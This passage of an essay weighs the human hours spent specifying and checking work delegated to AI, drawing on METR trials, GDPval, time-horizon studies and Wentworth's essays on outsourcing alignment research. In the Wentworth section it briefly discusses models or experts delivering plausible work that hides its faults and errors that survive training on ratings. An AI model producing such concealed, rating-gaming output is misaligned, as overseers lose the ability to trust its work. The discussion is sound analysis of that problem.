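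Reused instructions need upkeep. The analyst may have to recheck them whenever the company replaces its model. The O'Reilly essay warns that outdated plans and design documents left among a model's inputs start to interfere with the current ones. The analyst, for example, could have last year's definition of a cargo bike in the same folder as this year's.

### A trial with experienced programmers

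The best measurements of these hours come from programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run in the first half of 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The projects were old and averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's models of the time.

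The programmers completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. People evidently can't judge how much time AI saves or adds without measuring it, even on work they know well, so surveys that ask for such estimates require considerable caution.

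Becker and colleagues also labeled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing AI output, and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting about 4%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, so reviewing and cleanup came to about 11 minutes and waiting to about 5. The programmers saved less time on coding and searching than they spent on prompting, reviewing, cleanup, and waiting.

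The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations. This rate indicates how much effort went into output that nobody kept, though it isn't exactly the p of the time account, because one task can involve many generations. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and writing the solution himself. Accepted code also took work. Three-quarters of the programmers said they read every line of it, and all said they had to modify some.

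Some of the trouble came from what the programmers knew about their projects but had never written down. One described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case involving compatibility with older versions. The model's context didn't include the case, and he found this kind of knowledge very hard to supply. Another said that the AI made changes in the wrong places, like someone new to the project. This is mostly relational knowledge in Collins's sense. A comment beside the line could have explained the odd case, but somebody would have had to think to write it before the model removed the line. Becker and colleagues suspect that large, old projects accumulate more of this knowledge, although their evidence is mainly what the programmers told them.

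In the trial, Cursor's agent could search the project's files, so the programmers didn't have to supply every input. This should have made s smaller than it is for a bounded call in a decomposed workflow. Most of D is also missing, because Becker and colleagues asked the programmers to break up any job longer than two hours before submitting it, and that work probably fell outside the recorded time. The trial therefore measured mainly s, c and r, which alone were enough to eliminate the gain.

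### The cold start

AI slowed the programmers down more on tasks they already knew how to do. The evidence is moderate because it comes from comparing small groups of tasks, but the programmers' comments are consistent with it. One had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a new version of the code, and estimated that a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who maintained a very specialized part of his project, thought no agent could do better there than he could.

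In the time account, familiarity reduces W, the time to do the subtask, because an expert works fast. It increases s, the time to specify the subtask, because an expert has more unstated context to write down. It also makes checking faster. The person best placed to write the specification may therefore gain least from delegating the subtask.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of its model Claude and interviewed 53 of them. One said the biggest obstacle was probably the cold start, because he knew a lot about how his team's code worked that Claude lacked by default. He could have spent time perfecting a prompt, but "I'm just going to go and do it myself". If he could save that information in a file and attach it to every later call, he would have to write it down only once. When each task draws on a different part of what he knows,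 he has to write a new explanation each time.

Another employee didn't use Claude for tasks under ten minutes, where the single-subtask rule leaves only about eight minutes for the instruction and the check. A third praised it for everything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", which compares c with w. People who work with these tools every day seem to have reached roughly the same rule by trial and error.

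They were also selective, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. On average they reported being 50% more productive, but their answers about time clustered at opposite extremes, and some said they spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude. Those people mentioned debugging, cleaning up, and understanding code they hadn't written. These are self-reports by employees of the company that makes the model, and METR's trial is a good reason to doubt the average. The split in time spent is easier to believe, since a small change in s or p is enough to turn a gain into a loss.

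### Newer models and a harder measurement

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the programmers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for newly recruited programmers is 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI making no difference.

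METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. The data cover 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, but many other programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off some too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only 2. W is large for such tasks compared with the terms it is weighed against, so leaving them out hides the largest savings. Programmers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

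In its February 2026 progress report, METR concluded that recent models, unlike those of early 2025, speed programmers up materially. That seems right, though the size of the speedup is hard to tell. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median reported speedup was three times, but METR's own staff, who know how badly people misjudged this in 2025, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

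A newer pilot avoids the selection problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of active human time to speed up a program that trains a language model. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A better model can evidently cut the person's hours substantially, not only the machine's. However, the task suits AI unusually well because most of the result can be measured by timing the program and is easy to check. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot gives no value for W.

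Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to the public code of OpenAI's agent Codex and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours unaided. AI models estimated those hours, and no one recorded how long the contributors spent specifying and checking. If the estimates are roughly right, the time spent specifying (s) and checking (c) was small next to the time the work would have taken unaided (w) on those days, which makes a large saving possible.

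### Hours and errors that the account misses

Some of the labor falls on other people. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a 2026 case study of engineers' spending on AI, includes a survey of people who use coding agents. Of the 67 who described how they lost time, 49% mentioned wrong or poor output, 21% prompting and steering, and 18% checking. Of 299 respondents, 55% said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. If the analyst passes a weak draft to her editor, her c falls and the editor's rises, and the consultancy may record a saving.

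The account also treats an accepted result as a good one, although p is only the chance that the analyst accepts it. Someone who checks nothing has a c of zero and a p of one, so careless work looks most efficient. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this problem. A worker either does a task herself or delegates it to AI, chooses how hard to check, and redoes the task if she detects an error. In the default example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Delegation then matches the worker's own quality only if she catches at least 38% of the AI's errors, since 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.38 × 0.75 is about 0.75.

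Whether she will make that effort depends on who bears the consequences of failure. Suppose, with the same default numbers, that a worker of middling speed is so bad at spotting errors that checking isn't worth her effort. She gets 3.1 units from delegating without checking and 2.0 from doing the work herself, so she delegates. Her employer gets 4.9 units when she delegates and would have got 6.75 if she had done the work herself. Her choice is rational, and she may well report that AI saves her time. The basic model also leaves out the effort of writing the instruction, so it makes delegation look somewhat more attractive than it is.

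*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user's complaint that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work. The complaint comes from a Reddit forum, where people post about bad days more than ordinary ones, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. The researchers asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about ways an agent can go wrong, and the failures the users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Extra checking may therefore mainly catch the errors that would have done the least harm.

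Finally, W can be the wrong comparison when nobody would have done the subtask without AI. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened without it. Suppose the analyst uses AI to add Belgium to her report in three hours. Doing it by hand would have taken ten, and she would have left it out. She has spent three extra hours rather than saved seven, and whether that was worthwhile depends on whether her client wants to sell motors there.

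## Do comparisons with autonomous agents count the specification work?

The time account for divided work includes the hours spent dividing, specifying and checking. Most well-known measurements of AI systems start after somebody has written a clear statement of the task, and they leave out the hours spent writing it. A researcher who only wants to know how capable a model is can ignore those hours, but a company can't ignore them if it uses the same result to estimate how much labor it will save.

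### Requests written by professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's test of models on office work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and wholesale trade. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished piece of work. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared a model's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time.

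The people who wrote the requests had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. They based each task on a real piece of professional work, so they could know what a good result looked like before describing it. An average of five people then reviewed each task, and the writers revised it between reviews. One reviewer had to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete the task with the context provided. The graders later rated 89% of the requests as well specified and 8% as underspecified.

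Nobody has published the hours this took, but Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, roughly estimated the cost of the reviews alone. They assumed that each review took 109 minutes, the average time an expert needed to grade a model's deliverable, and multiplied by ordinary wages. The total is $566,296, or about $429 a task. On that assumption, the reviews took some nine hours a task, about as long as the tasks themselves, which took a professional 8.6 hours on average and were worth $391. Wan and colleagues have low to medium confidence in the figure and think it is probably too low, since it leaves out the drafting. It could also be too high, because reading a request may take less time than judging a finished deliverable. A benchmark also needs more care than a working client would take, since it uses each request many times.

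### What GDPval's savings include

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time an expert would save by trying a model first. In the simplest version, the expert runs the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's running time, R is the review time (109 minutes), H is the time to do the task by hand (404 minutes), and w is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to the professional's. In another version, the expert keeps running the model until a result is good enough, which takes (M + R)/w on average.

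Neither formula includes the time spent writing the request. The saving in each case is therefore the most time the expert could spend on the request before AI stopped saving any. The table gives this limit, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Preferred to the professional's work | Minutes left for the request, one try | Minutes left for the request, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
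| GPT-4o | 12.5% | None | None |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 6 | 22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 31 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 44 | 113 |

With GPT-5 and a single try, an expert who spent 45 minutes collecting the files and writing the request would have been better off doing the task themselves. Whether 45 minutes is a long time for a seven-hour task depends on how much the expert has to explain and who would otherwise do the work. A manager who delegates to a junior colleague has to write a request anyway, so only the extra detail that the model needs should count against it.

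Some other assumptions are unfavorable to the model. A result counts as a failure even if graders liked it only a little less than the professional's, and experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables most often judged them acceptable but weaker. The review time comes from people grading a task for the first time, and someone who wrote the request would probably be faster. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time normally spent reviewing a professional's work. But the formulas favor the model by giving no extra weight to catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures.

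These models date from 2025, and newer ones would succeed more often, which makes the omitted time spent on the request more important. If graders always preferred the model's work, the expert's time would fall from 404 minutes to about 114, making her 3.6 times as fast. Spending an hour on the request would reduce that to 2.3 times.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on requests cut to 42% of their original length. The cuts removed such things as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. They ran this test on an earlier version of the task set, so the scores aren't comparable with the main ones. Knowing how to approach the problem is part of the professional's skill, so the full requests supplied the model with some of that skill.

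GDPval also excludes work that involves extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, which would be the hardest work to put into a request. OpenAI's researchers did some specification work themselves, writing a general instruction that told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting. The instruction removed the black squares that had appeared in more than half of the model's PDF files. Together with some changes to the agent's software, it raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. Writing it added very little work per task, because the same text was used for all of them.

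### Contractors and maintainers

METR's time horizon is the human completion time at which a model is predicted to succeed on 50% of tasks. To estimate it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on 170 tasks, had each model attempt each task about eight times, and fitted a curve of success against human time. The strongest model in that paper, o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and later models have much longer horizons.

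Most of the longer tasks consist of instructions, starting files and a program that scores the result. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, even though the tasks can take many hours, because METR chose tasks that need much less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project. METR also had people complete every task at least once to confirm that the instructions were sufficient. Many of these attempts were by its own staff, and none count in the published human times. The scoring program needs a result in a fixed form, so somebody had to decide in advance what would count as success. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments.

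The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience but no specific knowledge of each task. Their times include reading the instructions, which took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, according to a review of 50 recordings. The human times therefore include understanding a specification but not writing one.

Kwa and colleagues also tested how much context matters, using a few real requests for changes to METR's own software that its staff had recently dealt with. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the software. In two of these requests, a short statement worked very differently.

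The first task description was little more than a pasted error message about a file that a program couldn't find. A maintainer fixed the problem in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, averaged 0.875 over six attempts, on a scale where 0.75 means that the maintainers could accept the change despite small flaws. The specification took almost no human work, since a computer had written it, and the agent found the rest of what it needed in the code. Delegating the repair would save a maintainer time only if pasting the message and checking the result took less than 5 minutes.

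The second issue concerned a statistical method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Apart from a title, its text was "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." A maintainer needed 20 minutes to fix it. A contractor spent 113 minutes and produced a change the maintainers wouldn't accept without corrections. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each scored zero in five attempts. The sentence was enough for someone who knew why the runs needed weights and how the rest of the analysis used them. Anyone else would have needed a longer explanation, which might well have taken the maintainer more time than the fix.

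Even in this small test, the researchers did some of the dividing. They split a third issue before giving it to the models because it contained two unrelated pieces of work. The model o1 averaged 0.85 on one half and scored zero on the other.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that a time horizon probably corresponds to the labor of a person with little context. If such people generally took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced maintainers, a horizon of 110 minutes would cover work that a maintainer does in 6 to 22 minutes. A handful of issues in one piece of software can't establish a general ratio, but context plausibly makes people faster in most jobs, where they work with files, colleagues and clients they have known for years. The models also did worse on "messier" tasks than on others of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both. Kwa and colleagues chose one month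 as a milestone partly because new employees begin to be useful around then, and they suggest that a system with a one-month horizon could acquire context as an employee does. If so, it would find out for itself much of what a decomposer now has to write down.

Kwa and colleagues note that people removed problems from SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software faults that Smékal drew on, if they weren't well specified or a program couldn't check them. A high score therefore reflects performance on requests that had already been checked for completeness. In an ordinary project nobody filters the reports first, and a maintainer who gets a vague one writes back to ask what it means. Automatic tests also add requirements that the report doesn't state. If a report asks for a clearer error message and the test accepts only one exact wording, a programmer could write a perfectly clear message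 and fail.

### A million correct moves

Researchers who promote divided work leave out the specification work too. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle requires moving a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, and every move was correct. Each call received the previous move and the current positions and returned the next move and the new positions.

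Several calls voted on each move, and a program accepted the first answer that led every other answer by three votes. If a call is right with probability p and the wrong answers all agree with each other, the chance that a lead of k votes picks the right move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With one error in a thousand calls, making a single call per move would have almost no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring a two-vote lead for each move gives a 35% chance, and requiring a three-vote lead gives 99.9%. The program also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because calls that had gone wrong tended to produce them. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time.

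All of this depends on the instruction, which contained the solution. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the call had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk where it was. A call can follow this rule without a plan, but somebody has to know that the rule solves the puzzle only when the number of disks is even. With 21 disks, the same instruction would lead to about two million moves that all follow the rule, but the stack would end up on the middle peg, which is the wrong one.

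Meyerson and colleagues say they set out to test execution (following a strategy), as distinct from insight (finding one). They assume that someone has already defined the steps, and they describe how to find good divisions automatically as an open question. They also report that models most often suggest the same strategy when nobody gives them one, so a person who didn't know the puzzle could probably have got the rule from a model. That is a fair point about a famous puzzle with a published solution, but it is less helpful for work where no one has written down a method.

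Knowing the right answer to every step also let the researchers measure each model's error rate on a sample of moves, then choose the cheapest model and the number of votes before the full run. The market analyst has no such answer key. She also couldn't easily use votes, because voting in this experiment required answers that matched exactly, and two sensible growth estimates will rarely be identical. The puzzle is a nearly ideal case because its specification includes a perfect test, so nobody had to check the million results. The paper's cost formula multiplies the number of steps by the price of a call and the number of votes, but omits the hours people spent on the rule, the format and the program that reads the answers.

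Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to have the models divide the task themselves. Some calls split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposed splits, and others solved the small pieces and combined them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, better than a single call in both cases. A person wrote only the general roles, and the models worked out how to divide each problem. Multiplication is a favorable case because schools have taught ways of dividing it for centuries. If the method carried over to less familiar work, it would remove much of the human labor of dividing tasks, but a person would no longer decide where to divide them.

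### One statement against many

Defenders of divided work can answer that an autonomous agent needs a specification too, since the analyst must make most of the same decisions either way. Counting all of her specification work against the divided workflow and none against the agent is as unfair as leaving that work out. A comparison should count only the difference in specification work between the two, which is smaller than the number of instructions suggests because she can attach shared text to every call.

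The invented report with twenty subtasks took the analyst 35 hours, of which 16 went into dividing and specifying. Suppose that with an agent she needs four hours to make the same decisions and two to write them down. The divided workflow then requires ten extra hours of specification rather than 16. Suppose also that she spends eight hours checking the agent's report and, if she rejects it, 40 hours writing the report by hand. If q is the chance that she rejects it, she spends an average of 14 + 40q hours when using the agent. The divided workflow takes less of her time only if q is above about 0.53. If she can usually repair a poor report in 20 hours rather than rewrite it, the agent takes less of her time at any value of q.

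These numbers are guesses, but they show that the result depends mainly on how the agent fails. One wrong definition in a long report may require changes on every page, whereas one in a bounded call may be noticed before anything else depends on it. An agent also can't look up limits that the client has never stated, as AM-Bench showed. A client who cares about such limits has to write them down for the agent too, perhaps more carefully, because an agent can reach more files than a call that receives two documents.

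### What a fair trial would record

To settle the matter, researchers would have to run the same tasks with autonomous agents and with short AI calls, and log the minutes people spend on each. The GDPval, time-horizon and million-step puzzle studies had other purposes and didn't do this.

A fair trial would begin with the client's original request, which is usually vague, instead of a polished statement. The participants would be people who normally do this kind of work for this kind of client, because METR's contractors show how misleading outsiders' times can be. Each task would go to at least two people, one working with short calls and the other with an agent, because someone who did the same task twice would learn from the first attempt what to ask for in the second. Each participant would use both designs on different tasks, with the order and assignment randomized, and both designs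 would use the same model and documents.

| Minutes spent on | With short calls | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the client needs | Before and during the division | Before and after writing the statement |
| Dividing | Choosing the calls and what each one receives | Reading or changing the agent's plan, if she does |
| Specifying | Every instruction, with shared text counted once | The statement and any answers to the agent's questions |
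| Checking | Each result and the combined whole | The final result and any steps she inspects |
| Repairing | Rewriting instructions, running calls again, redoing work by hand | Further instructions, new runs, redoing work by hand |
| Joining | Fitting the pieces together | Usually nothing |

The categories can overlap, as they did when the analyst found the gap in her definition of French sales. The log should therefore record both what a participant was doing and what she changed as a result. Screen recordings would capture more than a diary, though neither shows a decision that someone makes away from their desk. The log should also record waiting time separately.

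Measuring only time would reward careless work, so experts should grade all the results without knowing which design produced each one, as GDPval's graders did. The trial should also count the time needed to correct the errors they find. A third group working by hand would show whether either design saves time. A second round of similar tasks would show how much of the specification people can reuse, which probably favors short calls more than a single round would suggest.

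Such a trial would be expensive. METR's first trial with programmers left a wide margin of error around its estimate, and the difference between two ways of using AI may well be smaller than the difference between using AI and not using it. A cheaper first step would be to ask the people who write requests for a benchmark like GDPval to record when they start and finish. This would at least supply the time spent writing requests, which is missing from the benchmark's formulas.

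## Must a client know as much as the people who do the work?

Someone who divides a task among AI calls is a client, like anyone who hands work to other people. People were handing work to each other long before AI, so how much a client has to know is an old problem. Timing how long someone spends dividing a task wouldn't show whether a person who knew less could have divided it as well.

### Seven red lines

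John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), argues that a client has to know a great deal. His essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts from a comedy video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, because at most two lines on a flat sheet can be perpendicular to each other and a red line can't be green. The client still concludes that the job is possible in principle.

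Wentworth thinks this is what usually happens when people hand over intellectual work they couldn't do themselves. With luck, the expert ignores the incoherent parts of the request and delivers what the client needs. But the expert may also deliver work that looks right and hide its faults, or misjudge what the client wants. Sometimes the two misunderstand each other without realizing it.

The client in the video already has a competent expert in the room. Most clients have to find one, which also takes some expertise. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argued that managers without taste can't hire good designers. They can't recognize good work in a portfolio, and they can't rely on awards or earlier jobs, which depend largely on fashion. A person using a language model chooses among behaviors instead of applicants, by prompting the model or by rating its outputs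 during training. If she can't tell expert reasoning from a confident imitation, she will reward both.

Wentworth's example involves GPT-3, an early model that continued whatever text it received. A user asks it whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internals and reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss, relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them, decides to trust the answer, although it has no particular connection with what would happen. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this. Developers now train models to answer questions, which makes this mistake less likely, but a fluent forecast can still be no better than a guess.

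The most serious part of the argument is that in all these cases the client also fails to notice the failure. People usually get better at handing over work by seeing what went wrong and changing their instructions, but a client who sees nothing wrong has no reason to change them. The analyst caught the false figure of 40% growth in French cargo bike sales because she remembered the dealers' warehouses. Someone without that memory could have run the same call ten times and kept the wrong figure.

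Better tools can prevent some mistakes. Wentworth retells a story about an airplane whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever was identical to the flap lever beside it. Putting a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever solved the problem. But he thinks expertise is still needed, because a designer has to know which mistakes to expect. He is right, although one expert designer can serve many clients, just as one well-made instruction can be used in many calls.

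### Problems that resist division

Wentworth argued in 2022 that people are bad at dividing problems, and that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people knows it. He accepts that some work divides well, such as assembly-line work, and that a hundred people get more done in a month than one person does. That comparison is weak evidence that people divide problems well, because one of the hundred could do the whole job alone while the others watched. The important question is whether the group can succeed when nobody does a large part of the job.

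He was criticizing a family of proposals for solving hard research problems by dividing them into small questions, dividing those again, and giving each piece to a separate copy of a model. Such a plan has to divide nearly everything, so it will fail if even one piece can't be divided without losing some crucial consideration.

Defenders of these proposals answered that companies are a poor comparison. Employees have their own interests, which cause many of the troubles of large organizations, whereas copies of one model wouldn't compete for promotion. A designer could also write one careful procedure and use it for every copy, while the cost of training staff rises with their number. Wentworth replied that he had worked at companies of about twenty people who broadly shared the same goals and still had plenty of coordination problems. Somebody still has to find out what each piece of work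 is worth and who needs to know about it.

That reply is plausible, but both sides relied mostly on their impressions of organizations. The relay of ten-minute programmers supports Wentworth a little, though the programmers had no time to work out a good procedure beforehand.

His argument applies less to the market report, because the analyst doesn't have to divide everything. She kept the recommendation for herself, since it depends on all the other parts. But she had to recognize this dependence, and someone who knew little about market reports might have assigned the recommendation to a separate call. As in Parnas's example, dividing work well requires knowing in advance which decisions will affect several pieces.

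### When checking is enough

One reviewer of Wentworth's essay accepted that a client may misunderstand an expert, trust a bad one and fail to notice. But the reviewer thought Wentworth had neglected the main reason for hope, which is that people can usually check an idea more easily than they could have come up with it. If they couldn't, the reviewer argued, open debate would hardly work, and someone who solved a hard problem would be no more likely to convince others than someone who got it wrong.

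This reply is strongest where there is an accepted test. A reader who could never have found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture can verify it with a short calculation. The reply is weaker for the analyst's growth estimate, because nobody can compare it with the facts until the years it covers have passed. Until then the client has to judge the assumptions, which takes much the same knowledge as choosing them.

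Easy checking also doesn't fix a bad request. If the motor maker asks for sales of cargo bikes when it really needs to know how many old bikes workshops convert, every figure may pass every check, but the report will still be useless. In the video, the only fault is in what the client asks for.

Partial understanding also helps. Wentworth himself expects clients who know somewhat more to do somewhat better, except for a few who learn just enough to become overconfident. For a simple estimate of how much better, suppose a client accepts all good work, catches only some of the bad work, and sends back whatever she catches until she gets something she accepts. The table gives the share of accepted work that is good.

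| Share of bad work the client catches | If 20% of the work offered is good | If 90% of the work offered is good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 90% |
| Half | 33% | 95% |
| 90% | 71% | 99% |
| 99% | 96% | 99.9% |

When most of the work a client can get is bad, learning to catch half of the errors helps only a little, and most of the benefit comes as the client approaches expert judgment. When most of it is good, a client who knows nothing already does fairly well, and moderate knowledge removes about half of the remaining errors. Wentworth's pessimism therefore fits subjects where most of the available work is bad, as he believes is true of current ideas for aligning AI systems much more capable than people. His conclusion applies less well to German sales figures, which models get right fairly often.

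The calculation holds the client's skill at catching errors fixed, which may be too generous. If a supplier learns from her reactions, or a developer trains a model on her ratings, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones she misses. The reviewer considered a model trained to explain its answers as clearly as possible, but doubted that people who know little about a subject could tell whether such training still worked on new questions. The reviewer advised moving one step at a time and spending a long time on each proposal.

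People can commission a house or have surgery while knowing little about the work, partly because others have checked it for them. A building inspector looks at the foundations, a medical board has licensed the surgeon, and a court can award damages if things go badly. Someone who buys a week of AI calls usually has only the checks that the model's developer made without knowing the client's task.

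### What a nuclear operator must keep in-house

Operators of nuclear plants hire contractors for a lot of specialized work but remain legally responsible for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, therefore expects an operator to be an "intelligent customer" for any work it buys that could affect safety. Its guide for inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), breaks this into five abilities, which closely match what the analyst does with her calls.

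| What the operator must be able to do | The same ability in the market report |
|---|---|
| Recognize where and when work is needed | See that the report needs figures from each country before anyone estimates growth |
| Specify the work | Write the goal, inputs, limits and format |
| Choose suitable standards | Require a page reference for every number |
| Supervise and control the work | Look at the sales figures before other calls use them |
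| Evaluate and accept the result | Notice that France looks wrong |

An operator may hire contractors to prepare parts of its safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe. According to ONR, the operator must be able to confirm that the contractor is qualified, uses an appropriate method, and works from the right data and assumptions. It must also understand the limitations of the analysis, challenge it, and lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator. But even in an industry with every reason to be strict, ONR says the operator "need not necessarily have the depth of knowledge" to carry out the detailed analysis itself, which contradicts the strongest form of the skill claim.

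The regulator, ONR, requires an operator to keep enough competent people to understand how the plant is designed, how it runs, and why its safety case holds. One team, the design authority, looks after the integrity of the design for as long as the plant exists. ONR prefers these people to be employees, although it accepts some long-term contractors who train and work as employees do. When a company builds a new plant, much of the knowledge starts with the outside designer, so ONR expects the operator to plan how it will acquire that knowledge and depend less on the designer as construction proceeds.

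No one person needs to have all the knowledge. ONR treats the intelligent customer as a function of the whole organization and expects several trained people to share it, with plans for what happens if one of them leaves. It also bases the degree of oversight on the risk and the contractor's record. An operator can do less checking of a contractor who has repeatedly done well, though the operator stays responsible for the result.

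ONR's requirements are a regulator's judgment, not the result of a measured comparison of operators. The guide lists accidents and troubled projects in which decisions about contractors played a direct part, including the Buncefield oil depot explosion in 2005, the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, and the construction of new reactors at Flamanville and Olkiluoto. People investigated these cases because they had gone wrong, so companies that knew equally little but had no accident would not be on the list. Still, inspectors have to apply the requirements to real plants, and impractical ones would have caused constant trouble.

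### Why engine makers know more than they make

Keeping unused expertise costs money, and no regulator requires companies in a competitive market to do it, so companies that keep it probably need it. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied the control systems of aircraft engines, which regulate such things as fuel flow. They found that companies making complicated products need more knowledge than their own production requires. Even after outsourcing a component, a company has to cope with some technologies advancing faster than others, and with changes to one component affecting others in ways nobody predicted.

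Prencipe (2000) found that the engine makers knew how the components they bought work inside as well as how they fit together, because engineers need this knowledge to specify the components, assess and test them, and build them into the engine. So a client who knows only what goes into and comes out of each piece may be unable to judge it. Having to know how the pieces work inside is a stricter requirement than ONR's, at least for parts that change quickly.

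According to Brusoni and Prencipe's *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (2001), whether a company can do without such knowledge depends on how fast the technologies behind the components change and on whether people can predict how the components will affect each other.

| | Effects between parts are predictable | Effects between parts are unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies change slowly | Buy parts on the market, as with personal computers | Buy parts but keep knowledge of how they interact, as with cars |
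| Technologies change fast | Follow many specialists and keep the ability to combine their work, as with new drugs | Do most of it in-house, as with mobile phone systems |

Carmakers need this knowledge even though their industry is fairly stable. Suppliers with their own expertise design and make many of the parts, but the noise and vibration a driver notices at a given speed depend on subtle links between the body, chassis, engine and drive train. Parts that are good separately may make a car that doesn't work well, and only the carmaker is in a position to understand why.

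Fujitsu benefited from knowledge it had seemed not to need. Like its competitors, it bought many hard disk components from suppliers, but kept doing research on them. When a new type of read head made the components depend on each other more closely, Fujitsu adapted most successfully. Companies that had given up the knowledge along with the production had more trouble. Success stories like this are easy to pick afterwards, and Fujitsu may have had other advantages.

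Turkina, Van Assche and Mudambi (2025), in *Cross-border innovation for global value chain orchestration*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They collected data on 829 links between the five leading engine makers and their suppliers, partners and subsidiaries from 2002 to 2014, along with about 280,000 patents. The five had patents in a wider range of technical fields than the other companies, and the gap widened as engines became more complex. So the companies that assemble the engines do have broader knowledge than those that make the parts.

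But patents record what a company has invented, which is only a rough guide to what its engineers can judge. The leading companies also design and build a great deal themselves, and their breadth may come from this rather than from the need to supervise others. Their breadth hasn't prevented problems either. Rolls-Royce had to replace faulty turbine blades, and a problem with a General Electric engine delayed the first flight of a Boeing airliner in 2019.

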